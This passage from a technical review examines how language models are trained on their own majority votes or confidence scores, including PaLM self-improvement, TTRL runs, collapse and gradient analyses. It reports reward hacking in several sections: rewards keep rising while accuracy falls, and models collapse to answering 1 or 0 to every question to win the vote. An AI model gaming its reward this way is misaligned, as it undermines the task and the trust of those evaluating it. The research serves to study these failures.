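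Jiaxin Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models have more implicit reasoning for the method to draw on. UL2 also had less to gain from its own votes, since on GSM8K voting was only one point better than a single rationale. But that can't be the whole explanation, because on DROP voting was 5.7 points better and training captured only 0.3 points of that gain. UL2 also has a different architecture from PaLM, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

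In *ReGenesis*, Peng, Xia and colleagues (2024) tried the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions. They trained a separate copy on each of five datasets and tested it on new questions from that dataset, without worked examples in the prompt. NumGLUE is a collection of arithmetic tasks. The last column gives results for the original model with three worked examples in its prompt. All figures are for one rationale.

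| | Original | Trained on majority answers | Trained on answers that match a key | Original with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 51.8 | 57.4 | 68.3 |
| NumGLUE | 40.6 | 46.5 | 51.8 | 47.2 |
| ARC | 77.2 | 67.9 | 75.9 | 79.1 |
| ReClor | 57.6 | 51.8 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| StrategyQA | 77.4 | 78.3 | 80.2 | 80.8 |

A single round of training on majority answers helped with mathematics but made the model worse on ARC and ReClor, and the average over the five sets hardly changed. Peng's team used different training settings from the original experiment, so the difference in results may not be due to the model alone.

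The gains on unseen tasks did not reappear either. Peng and colleagues took the copies trained with an answer key and tested them on six further datasets. Every copy's average majority-vote accuracy across the six fell, by 1.2 to 7.7 points depending on which dataset it had trained on. Training on a mixture of questions may have protected PaLM, since each copy had trained on only one kind.

### Why wrong labels did limited damage

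Roughly a quarter of PaLM's pseudo-labels were wrong if the GSM8K training questions were about as hard as the test questions. Jiaxin Huang and colleagues compared the majority answers on the training questions with the answer key, which they used only for this analysis. A majority answer was more likely to be right when more of the 32 rationales agreed on it. Wrong answers tended to have narrow majorities, so they usually contributed fewer training examples, because the method keeps every rationale that agrees with the majority.

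Suppose the majority answer is right on 744 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 256. Suppose also, using figures invented for illustration, that 24 rationales agree with each right majority answer and 10 with each wrong one. The training set then has 17,856 rationales that lead to a right answer and 2,560 that lead to a wrong one. Although 26% of the majority answers are wrong, only 13% of the rationales lead to a wrong answer. A limit on the number of rationales per question, like the one in ReST-EM, would weaken this protection.

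UL2 is a more extreme case. Its vote was right on only 6.4% of the GSM8K test questions, so the great majority of its training labels were probably wrong too, yet its accuracy did not fall. A likely reason is that its wrong answers were scattered, so few rationales supported any one of them.

Later measurements confirm that agreement helps predict whether an answer is correct, though how well varies a lot. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) compares an answer's share of the vote with its accuracy using Somers' D, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1. It reports values of 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on the harder MATH problems and 0.92 on a set of logic puzzles. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports weaker links on other models and benchmarks. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority was positive in all twelve cases but never exceeded 0.6.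 The two measures are not directly comparable, but the second results mean that many wrong answers have broad support, and those would contribute the most rationales to the training data.

In the December 2023 revision of their paper, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues cite evidence that confidence predicts accuracy better in larger models, and they conclude that the method suits large models best. The results for Mistral fit this view. Filtering with an answer key instead of a vote raised its accuracy by 5.6 points on GSM8K and 8.0 on ARC, so wrong labels may have hurt its performance considerably. But some of the gain may have come from correct rationales that lost the vote, which an answer key keeps. Nobody reported the same comparison for PaLM, so the effect of its wrong labels is unknown.

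### What the training data had to contain

The team also varied the training data, using GSM8K. The table shows the accuracy of a single response with prompts for a rationale and with prompts for only the answer.

| | With a rationale | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.5 | 17.9 |
| Trained on answers without rationales | 61.6 | 23.6 |
| Trained on rationales in one format | 69.4 | 29.2 |
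| Trained on all four formats | 73.5 | 32.2 |

Training on majority answers alone gave 5.1 of the 17.0 points, so most of the improvement depended on the rationales. Jiaxin Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between one format and four to overfitting to the prompt's style.

Training on rationales in one format also improved performance on answer-only prompts by 11.3 points, compared with 5.7 points for training on bare answers. The rationales may have taught the model some arithmetic that it could use without writing out the steps. The published results also don't rule out the possibility that the trained model had started writing out its steps unprompted.

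To reduce the human contribution further, the team gave PaLM ten real GSM8K questions in random order and had it continue the list with new ones. They kept only questions on which its answers largely agreed. After training on these, the model scored 66.2% with one rationale and 78.1% by voting, about half the improvement it got from the real training questions. The agreement filter probably favoured easy questions, a problem that later systems try to solve when they generate their own questions.

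In a further experiment, without fine-tuning, the team replaced the human-written worked examples in the prompt with ones PaLM wrote after the instruction "Let's think step by step". Prompting PaLM this way gives the right answer to only 43.0% of GSM8K questions. With these examples in its prompts, a vote over 40 rationales was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 74.4% with human-written ones. The comparison somewhat favours the model's examples, because the team used 80 of them, spread over 20 different prompts, and only eight human-written ones. Even so, worked examples can evidently be useful when many of them may be wrong.

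### Better reasoning or a better format?

A model can lose marks on problems it can solve if it skips steps, runs past the length limit (256 tokens in these experiments) or states its answer in a form that the grading program cannot parse. Rationales that pass the vote have at least reached an answer that the program could parse. Training on them could therefore raise both single-rationale and majority-vote accuracy by improving the model's presentation without improving its reasoning.

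The results for Mistral offer some support for this explanation. Training raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 44.0% to 51.8%, but putting three worked examples in the untrained model's prompt raised it to 68.3%. The untrained model with examples also beat the model trained on majority answers on the other four datasets. Peng and colleagues used worked examples to generate the training rationales but left them out of the test, so the training may have taught Mistral to behave as if the examples were there.

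PaLM's results are harder to dismiss in this way, because the team also gave the original model worked examples in its prompt when testing it. However, those examples may not have been enough to teach it every task. Training raised answer-only accuracy from 55.8% to 66.9% on ANLI-A3 and from 84.4% to 92.0% on OpenBookQA. With a rationale, the trained model scored 67.3% and 93.0%. Writing out the reasoning therefore made almost no difference on these sets after training, and the model may mainly have learned what the questions required. On GSM8K, the trained model still did far better with a rationale than without.

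A comparison with Yuan's team also suggests that the training taught PaLM format. Even with an answer key, their LLaMA models closed at most half of the gap to majority voting on GSM8K, whereas PaLM closed 95% without one. The LLaMA models had already been trained on human-written GSM8K solutions, so they had less left to learn about format. But the models also differed greatly in size, which could explain the result just as well.

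To separate the two explanations, the team could have counted unreadable or cut-off responses before and after training, or trained a model on well-formed rationales chosen without regard to the vote. They reported neither test, so it remains uncertain how much of the gain comes from better reasoning.

### Self-improvement or pseudo-labelling?

The paper first appeared anonymously, and within about a week readers of the forum LessWrong were discussing it in a thread titled *Paper: Large Language Models Can Self-improve*. One commenter objected that it gave a new name to semi-supervised learning, the decades-old study of partly labelled data. Precedents raised in the thread included image classifiers that trained on their own averaged predictions and AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, which trained on its own high-confidence predictions. Another reader replied that semi-supervised methods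 start from a small set of true labels, while this method uses none.

The objection is right that the basic procedure is pseudo-labelling. The reply is right that no gold label served as a training target, but it omits the worked examples in the prompt, which people wrote and which influenced every rationale. The method's newer element is its use of agreement among several lines of reasoning to choose the pseudo-labels, rather than the confidence score of a single prediction.

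Another commenter accepted the term "self-improvement" but pointed out that in AI safety discussions of the 2010s it had meant an AI redesigning its own architecture. They also found it strange that narrowing a model's outputs would bring them closer to the truth. A third suggested that the original model's picture of the world was inconsistent, and that forcing it to be consistent would make it more accurate if it was already roughly right. The weaker model in the coat example does not meet that condition.

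Someone in the thread also worried that the method resembles a child practising only the mathematics they already feel confident about, which could leave weak skills untouched and reinforce bad ones. A commenter replied that learners need some minimum competence before they can judge their own attempts. The results for UL2 and Mistral are compatible with that reply, although neither experiment tested it directly.

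The paper reports only one round of training, so it leaves open one reader's question about whether further rounds would bring further gains. Its main results also come from a single model. *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that the method needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. It also traces later methods such as TTRL back to this experiment. TTRL uses the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning, so it can take a new vote at every update.

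## Long reinforcement learning runs rewarded by the model's own agreement or confidence

Jiaxin Huang's team took one vote among the model's answers to each question, then trained the model on the results. In 2025, two groups used voting in reinforcement learning, taking a new vote at every update. Accuracy at first rises about as fast as it does with an answer key, but in many longer runs it later collapses, and some models end up giving the same answer to every question.

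### A new vote at every update

Zuo and colleagues named their method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because it trains a model on the test questions themselves, without the answers. Shafayat and colleagues developed the same reward at about the same time for a method they called self-rewarded training, which they used mostly on ordinary training questions. Each update uses 16 new questions. The current model writes 32 responses to each question, and a program takes the vote among the readable answers. The developers then update the model with the majority reward before the next vote.

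The vote adds almost no compute, because reinforcement learning with an answer key also needs many responses to each question. A wrong pseudo-label is also no longer permanent, because the next vote on the same question may come out right if training on other questions improves the model. But the votes can also get worse, because every update changes the model that produces them.

### Rewards based on confidence

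Other methods drop the vote and reward a response according to how confident the model was when writing it. He et al. compared four of these methods with the majority reward. In the table, the response has $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $p_t$ is the model's distribution over tokens at that position, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over tokens.

| Reward | Formula | A response earns more when |
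|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 or 0 | its final answer is the most frequent one |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel p_t)$ | the distributions are far from uniform |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | the model has few plausible choices at each position |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | its tokens are likely on average |
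| Probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | the response as a whole is likely |

These rewards don't require a final answer that a program can extract, so they could in principle work for essays as well as mathematics. However, they depend on the whole text, so a response can get a higher reward through changes unrelated to its answer. For example, if every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has one of 0.00003, so the probability reward strongly favours short responses.

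Averaging over tokens removes that advantage but favors responses padded with predictable text. If the 100-token response then repeats itself for 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, its average log-probability rises from −0.105 to −0.034, so it earns a higher reward even though the repetition adds nothing to the solution.

Confidence rewards also keep pushing the model toward higher confidence after its responses to a question all agree. A majority reward has no further effect at that point, because every response gets an advantage of zero. Confidence, however, nearly always differs a little between responses, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which turns even tiny differences into full-sized updates.

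### Matching gold labels, then answering 1

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of competition problems, once with the majority reward and once with gold labels. They averaged pass@1 over three other sets, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. With the majority reward, accuracy peaked at roughly double the original model's, whichever training set they used. With 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 older AIME problems, that peak matched the best result with gold labels to within statistical uncertainty.

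The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems that are harder than those in MATH. Both kinds of training again improved accuracy at a similar rate at first. The majority-reward run peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at 75% of the accuracy that gold-label training eventually reached, and then fell steeply while the gold-label run kept improving. As accuracy fell, the average majority reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped.

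After 1,200 updates, the model answered 1 to every prompt and surrounded the answer with unrelated, almost random text. One complete response was the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. Giving the same answer every time earned the maximum reward because all 32 responses agreed. A check on the variety of the model's wording would have missed the problem because the text around the answer still varied.

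At 16 questions per update, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, or between 37% and 55% of the set. The model had not yet seen any question twice, so repeated votes on the same question, which the theory describes, cannot explain the rise or the start of the fall. Both must have come from training on some questions changing the answers to others.

The early match with gold labels is also weaker evidence for the vote than it looks, because random rewards can raise the scores of some Qwen models too. Part of the early gain may therefore not depend on which answers are rewarded.

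The collapse also occurred on MATH when training continued beyond two passes through the data (about 1,500 updates). Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model with no further training on reasoning tasks, also collapsed on DAPO, but it stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on the AIME problems.

### Five rewards on one model

He and colleagues asked whether better settings would prevent the fall. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with 64 questions per update and eight responses to each, so one pass through the data took about 270 updates. Training with the majority reward again matched or beat training with gold labels at first. Later, the reward kept rising while test accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking.

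They varied four settings for each reward. For the majority reward, the results were:

- **Sampling temperature.** At 0.6 and 0.8, the accuracy of the votes became unstable early on. At 1.2, training stayed stable for longer but reached a lower peak than at 1.0.
- **Updates per batch.** Splitting each batch into 64 small updates brought collapse within 20 steps, and a single update per batch lasted longest. With many small updates, the later ones use responses and votes from a model that has since changed.
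- **Penalty for leaving the original model.** A penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.
- **Responses per question.** With 32 responses, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer, it lasted the full pass.

The penalty's weakness is consistent with the theory. At $\beta = 0.005$, the odds of the majority answer can still rise by a factor of up to $e^{200}$, so the penalty sets no practical limit.

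The effect of more responses is more surprising, because a vote over more samples is less subject to chance. He et al. suggest that the larger vote strengthens the push toward the majority and so speeds up the whole process. If so, the sampling errors in a small vote slow it down. When they combined the most stable settings in one extended run, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

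The five rewards failed in different ways, even after He and colleagues tuned each one separately. Under the probability reward, responses became very short. Under both entropy rewards, the model filled its responses with repeated text. These are the two shortcuts the formulas allow. Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass. The number of responses and the size of the updates hardly affected self-certainty, but it improved accuracy less.

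### How long different models last

For each model, He and colleagues recorded the "model collapse step", the first step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of responses that get the same reward from the vote as from an answer key. If the vote picks the right answer, every response gets the correct reward, and if it picks a wrong one, responses with a different wrong answer still correctly get 0.

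In a batch of 64 questions with eight responses each, a single question with a correct vote would keep reward accuracy at 8/512, or 1.6%, at least. For accuracy to fall below 1% at the collapse step, the vote must therefore be wrong on every question, and nearly every response must either agree with the wrong vote or be a correct answer that lost to it.

Models differed widely in how long they took to collapse. The base model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and a version fine-tuned on worked responses lasted longer. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy was near zero by step 200, while that of a similarly sized Qwen model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed above 80% throughout. Larger models did not last longer. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3B Llama model outlasted the 8B version by about 40 steps.

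He and colleagues then tested whether the step at which a model collapses predicts how much it gains from training with gold labels. They ran seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families with settings that bring on collapse quickly, and the models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of gold-label training, and the collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. The seven test runs generated about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for the gold-label runs.

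The result is useful but comes from only seven models. Three collapsed within 22 steps and four lasted more than 110, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups. The correlation is also hard to reconcile with the finding about size, since it would suggest that the smaller model in each pair has more to gain from gold-label training.

Measuring the collapse step requires gold labels, although He and colleagues present it as a measure that doesn't. They define it using reward accuracy, which compares the vote's rewards with those from an answer key. A sudden rise in agreement might serve as a substitute, but it would also occur in a model that had become consistently right.

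### Other models and subjects

Most of these runs used mathematics problems. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also trained models on science questions and compared the majority and self-certainty rewards with rewards based on an answer key. Each run used 1,024 questions that the model had solved between one and 15 times in 16 attempts, spread as evenly as possible over that range, so the model began with an accuracy of about 50% on its training set. Selecting these questions required an answer key, although the majority and self-certainty rewards did not.

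The majority reward improved only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had trained on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but not the extra mathematical training, collapsed on the science questions after a sharp jump in reward. The training questions were neither too hard nor too easy for each model, so difficulty alone cannot explain these failures. Rahman and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to what the models learned before reinforcement learning.

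Qwen2.5-3B improved on the science questions for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates. Rahman and colleagues report that it then gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. In two responses they print from step 846, the model correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose and derives the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, but answers 0 both times.

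Two printed responses are a small sample, but in both the reasoning survived and the final answer no longer followed from it, unlike in the collapsed responses of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A model with a measured accuracy of zero may therefore still be able to solve the problems. The majority reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not reward the model for keeping its reasoning readable or for giving the answer that its reasoning reaches.

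Self-certainty failed in every setting that Rahman and colleagues tried. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed on mathematics after about 200 updates. But self-certainty stayed stable in the experiments by He and colleagues, who used a different model and more questions. Their ranking of the five rewards may not hold for other models.

In a broader comparison of the majority reward with an entropy reward called RENT, Haoyu Wang and colleagues trained five models on each of six test sets without using the answers. They reported accuracy at the end of training rather than its peak. The table counts the 30 model and test set pairs by how their final accuracy compared with the original model's.

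| | Higher | Lower | Training collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority reward (TTRL) | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Entropy reward (RENT) | 7 | 12 | 11 |

The comparison somewhat favours the majority reward, which used 32 responses per question while RENT used eight. Even so, the difference in results is large, and it is consistent with the reasons for expecting problems with rewards that depend on the whole text.

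Two of the three collapses with the majority reward occurred on AIME 2025, where the models began with accuracies of 0.8% and 0.3%, so almost every vote must have been wrong. Models can also collapse from a higher starting accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions. These questions have up to ten options, so a model would score about the same by choosing the same letter every time.

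### Comparing the runs with the theory

If each question kept its original majority answer, as Theorem 1 of He and colleagues assumes, accuracy would level off at the original model's majority-vote accuracy. Real runs have ended both above and below that level.

He and colleagues report the clearest case of a trained model scoring above the original model's majority vote. They ran TTRL on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 for 100 passes and compared the result with the original model's vote over 1,024 samples.

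| | Original model, majority vote | After TTRL, single response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8 | 68.1 |

The larger model's gain is about five questions. Some votes must have changed from wrong to right, because the gain could not have happened if the model's answers to each question had only moved toward the original majority answer. The size of the effect is uncertain. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the same 7B model on its test questions, its majority vote improved only modestly.

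Haoyu Wang and colleagues tracked individual questions in a run on 83 AMC problems. The model learned to solve most, but not all, of the problems that its original vote had got right, along with a few others.

The runs that collapsed contradict the theory much more strongly. The theory assumes that a question's majority answer never changes, so a correct majority answer should stay correct. But at the collapse step, the majority answer is wrong on every question in the batch, including any that the model originally answered correctly. He et al. say that Theorem 1 explains why the collapse step is predictive, yet the theorem rules out this kind of collapse. They confirmed the assumption by training on one problem at a time, so no other questions could interfere.

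Because a model uses the same parameters for all questions, a rare answer could become its answer to every question. Suppose that on any question, the model gives a stock answer, such as 1, with probability $s$, and otherwise attempts the question. The log-odds of $s$ is a single parameter shared across all questions. On the easy 40% of questions, 80% of the model's attempts agree on the right answer. On the other 60%, the most common answer among its attempts is wrong and accounts for at most 10% of them. The stock answer is always wrong.

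The stock answer wins the vote on a hard question when $s$ exceeds $0.1(1-s)$, which happens once $s$ is above about 9%. On an easy question, $s$ must be above 44%. The table gives the average push on the shared parameter, in multiples of $s(1-s)$.

| Probability of the stock answer | Questions where it wins the vote | Push from the majority reward | Push from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | none | −0.38 | −0.32 |
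| 9% to 44% | hard | +0.28 | −0.32 |
| Above 44% | all | +1.00 | −0.32 |

In the middle row, the hard questions contribute +0.60 and the easy ones −0.32, so training makes the stock answer more common on all questions, including easy ones where it is still losing the vote. Once its share passes 44%, it wins the vote on those too, and training on every question then reinforces it. Final accuracy falls to zero, whereas a theory that treats questions separately would predict 40%.

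The example is far simpler than a real model, but it reproduces several features of the experiments. Collapse is sudden because the push changes direction at one threshold and grows more than threefold at the next. Training with an answer key avoids it because the stock answer never earns a reward. The models' settling on 0 and 1 is also unsurprising, because these are plausible answers to many questions and can gain from votes on all of them.

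The example can also explain why some runs stay stable. It holds the agreement among the model's other answers fixed, but real training increases it. If agreement on the hard questions first rose from 10% to 50%, the stock answer would need a probability of 33% to win there, and it might never reach that. Chance also matters, because when answers to a hard question are scattered, a stock answer can win a vote of eight responses by appearing only twice.

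Experiments with fixed votes give this explanation mixed support. If developers take all the votes before training, a stock answer cannot gain votes by becoming more common. Shafayat and colleagues trained on such votes and saw no collapse. But He and colleagues also fixed the votes when they took 1,024 gradient steps on one old set of responses, and accuracy on new questions still fell to zero. Changing votes therefore cannot be the only cause of collapse.

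## Why wrong labels often do little harm: measurements on single problems and gradients

A run with the majority reward often improves for hundreds of updates before it collapses, even though many of its pseudo-labels are wrong. To find out why, He and colleagues trained models on single problems and small sets of problems, and Wilson and colleagues measured the gradients that make up each update.

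### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random problems from MATH-500, with 100 passes over each problem. They used the trajectory-level entropy reward instead of a vote. This reward favours responses whose tokens are likely on average. The correctness of the greedy answer changed on only three problems, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model just became more confident in the answer it already gave.

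The result depended on whether the highest-reward response was usually right. It usually was on the two corrected problems, although greedy decoding gave a wrong answer at first. On the problem that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward response kept switching between right and wrong answers.

The team then chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, trained the model on each one separately, and tested it on two problems it had not trained on. Both test problems went from wrong to right. These were the two problems the model had corrected when trained on them directly, so its highest-rated responses to them were probably already right. Sharpening the model on an unrelated problem, even toward a wrong answer, was enough to make the model give those responses. But two hand-picked successes do not show that training on an unrelated problem usually helps,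 and the team did not count how many other problems went from right to wrong.

Training on one problem can affect many others. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem with a gold label can match training on thousands.

In a harsher test, He and colleagues trained with the majority reward on 32 problems for which more than 40% of the original model's responses gave the same wrong answer. One or two majority votes matched the gold label in a few early steps, and none did after 100 steps. Scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose, and the model did not collapse. The team suggests that the model memorized 32 wrong answers without changing its general behaviour. That could explain why training did no harm, but it doesn't explain why the scores rose.

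### What a wrong label can still teach

Even a wrong label rewards only readable answers, so better formatting may explain the gain, as it may have for PaLM. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested how much a model can learn from wrong labels. They started from a published set of problems labelled with supposedly wrong answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. About 16% of these labels were correct or could not be ruled out, which had inflated earlier results with "wrong" labels. They removed these problems and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769.

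Pass@1 rose above the original model's but stayed 8.5 to 10 points below the result with correct labels, and it was no better than with a reward for putting any answer in the required box. With more than one attempt, pass@k fell up to 6.1 points below the original model's. He et al. did not compare against a format-only reward, so their gain from 32 wrongly labeled problems may also have come from better formatting.

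When the majority vote is wrong, most of the rewards can also still be correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a TTRL run in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose that, out of 32 responses, four share a wrong answer, one is right and the other 27 give various other wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the four and wrongly rejects the right one, but it correctly rejects the other 27.

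This figure is only partly reassuring, because every response the vote rewards in this example is wrong. Training on this question alone would make the wrong answer more common. The explanation for why accuracy still rises must come from the other questions in the batch.

### A question mostly moves with its batch

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, once with gold labels and once with the majority reward. Both runs used the same 256 mathematics questions at each step, with 16 responses per question. At the start, the majority answer was right on only about a third of the questions.

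Each update adds up the gradients from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to one set of parameters. With the notation used for reinforcement learning earlier, the update for $B$ questions is

$$G(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i(r), \qquad g_i(r) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient from question $i$ and $A_{ij}$ is the advantage of its $j$th response. A wrong label changes only its own $g_i$.

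A question's own gradient has little influence on the model's output, even on that question. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, it accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in that output for two Qwen3 models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figure was 0.83% with 64 questions.

These percentages understate the influence because the underlying measure grows with the square of the change. In the team's test, a step ten times as long gave a value about 100 times as large. A share of 0.38% thus corresponds to about 6% of the size of the change, and 0.83% to about 9%. The rest of the batch still accounts for most of the change, but less so in small batches. In batches of eight questions, the published share was between 3% and 30%.

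In the first training batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but at least one correct response. By a first-order estimate, the update with majority-vote labels still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these questions. Nearly all of this improvement came from training on other questions, which helped about as much as it would have with gold labels.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

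The majority-vote update can differ from the gold update in length, in direction or in both. Wilson and colleagues separate the two:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp, \qquad R_\perp = \frac{\lVert E_\perp \rVert}{\lVert G_{\text{gold}} \rVert}$$

The shrinkage, $\lambda$, is the fraction of the gold update missing from the vote-based update, and it acts like a lower learning rate. The remainder, $E_\perp$, is perpendicular to the gold update and moves the model in a direction that gold labels would not. Its relative size, $R_\perp$, is the misdirection.

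At step 20 of the majority-vote run, shrinkage was 0.02 and misdirection was 0.24. This means the update from majority-vote labels retained 98% of the update from gold labels and pointed about 14 degrees away from it.

### Why errors that differ between questions fall behind

Misdirection depends on whether the errors from different questions point the same way. For $B$ vectors $v_i$ of length $s$, with an average cosine of $\rho$ between pairs, the squared length of the sum is

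$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle = B s^2 \big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)$$

The squared length of the sum contains $B$ squared lengths and $B(B-1)$ products between pairs. If the vectors share no common component, then $\rho = 0$ and the sum has length $s\sqrt{B}$, as in a random walk. If they share even a small component, the pair terms dominate once $B$ is well above $1/\rho$, and the length grows in proportion to $B$.

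On the coat problem, a wrong vote favours the idea that a rise and a fall of the same percentage cancel out. On a geometry problem, it might favour using a diameter as a radius. These errors are largely unrelated, but careful calculation helps on both problems, so in a large batch the signal favouring careful calculation can outweigh the errors.

In the table's example, a quarter of the labels are wrong. Each error is as long as a gold gradient and at right angles to the total gold update. The gold gradients have an average cosine of 0.02. The last two columns show the misdirection.

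| Questions in the batch | Errors share no direction | Errors are as aligned as the gold gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 64 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1,024 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

In the middle column, misdirection approaches zero as the batch grows. In the last, it never falls below 0.25. More generally, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, the lower limit is

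$$R_\perp \to \varepsilon\, \frac{s_e}{s_g} \sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

where $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ are the typical length and alignment of the errors, and $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ are those of the gold gradients. Wilson and colleagues call errors coherent when they share a direction. If they do not, $\rho_e$ is zero and so is the limit, however many labels are wrong.

### What the gradients show

To test this, the team compressed the gradient of each response to 65,536 numbers. They could then calculate the update that any reward would produce from the same responses, without retraining the model.

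A direct comparison of two updates is misleading because most of a question's gradient is specific to that question. Even two gold updates from different questions had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84. The team therefore split the questions into halves and corrected for this sampling noise:

$$c = \frac{\cos(\text{vote}, \text{gold})}{\sqrt{\cos(\text{gold}, \text{gold}) \cdot \cos(\text{vote}, \text{vote})}}$$

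Each cosine compares an update from one half with an update from the other. A corrected value of 1 means that the two rewards' updates, averaged over many questions, point in the same direction.

| Starting model | Gold and gold | Vote and gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
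| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

Values above 1 are due to sampling error. The intervals are also consistent with some difference in direction, since a cosine of 0.988 corresponds to an angle of 9 degrees and 0.921 to 23 degrees.

The errors behaved as the theory requires. At the start of training, the average cosine between gold gradients from different questions was 0.022 where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The average cosine between errors from different questions was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. As the batch size $B$ increased, the total error grew almost exactly as $\sqrt{B}$, while the gold update grew faster, closer to linearly. The part of the gold signal shared across questions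 became larger than the rest of that signal at roughly 40 to 50 questions, well below the 256 used in training.

The main comparison leaves out questions on which every response was right or every response was wrong, because gold labels produce no update there, although the vote often does. Including these questions for the 4B model hardly changed the corrected cosine but raised misdirection in the batch of 256 from 0.43 to 0.75. Actual updates are therefore noisier than those in the main comparison.

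Part of the shared signal may also come from formatting. At the first step, a third of the 4B model's responses had no readable answer, and both rewards gave those responses zero. Both therefore favoured readable answers on every question, whether or not the labels were correct. On the 1.7B model, even rewarding agreement with one randomly chosen response's answer gave a corrected cosine of 0.96. Wilson and colleagues did not include a format-only reward in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the agreement concerns mathematics.

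### The same number of errors, arranged differently

If coherence matters more than the number of errors, two sets of labels with the same error rate should have very different effects. An experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base tested this by changing gold rewards in two ways. One version flipped rewards at random. The other flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses correct.

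| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, length rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips shorten the expected update but don't change its direction. If each reward $r$ flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its average becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)r$. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant, so the expected update is the gold update multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 20% of rewards flipped, it keeps 60% of its length. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) generalizes this factor to $J$, one minus the rate of wrongly accepted answers minus the rate of wrongly rejected ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, that analysis predicts slower learning when $J$ is positive, no learning when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative.

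The length rule favours short responses on every question, so its errors add up. Confidence-based rewards have a milder form of the same problem because they also favour a certain kind of response on every question. Self-certainty had a corrected cosine of 0.90 on this model, or 0.97 after the team controlled for response length. On the two Llama models, the length-controlled figures were only 0.79 and 0.76.

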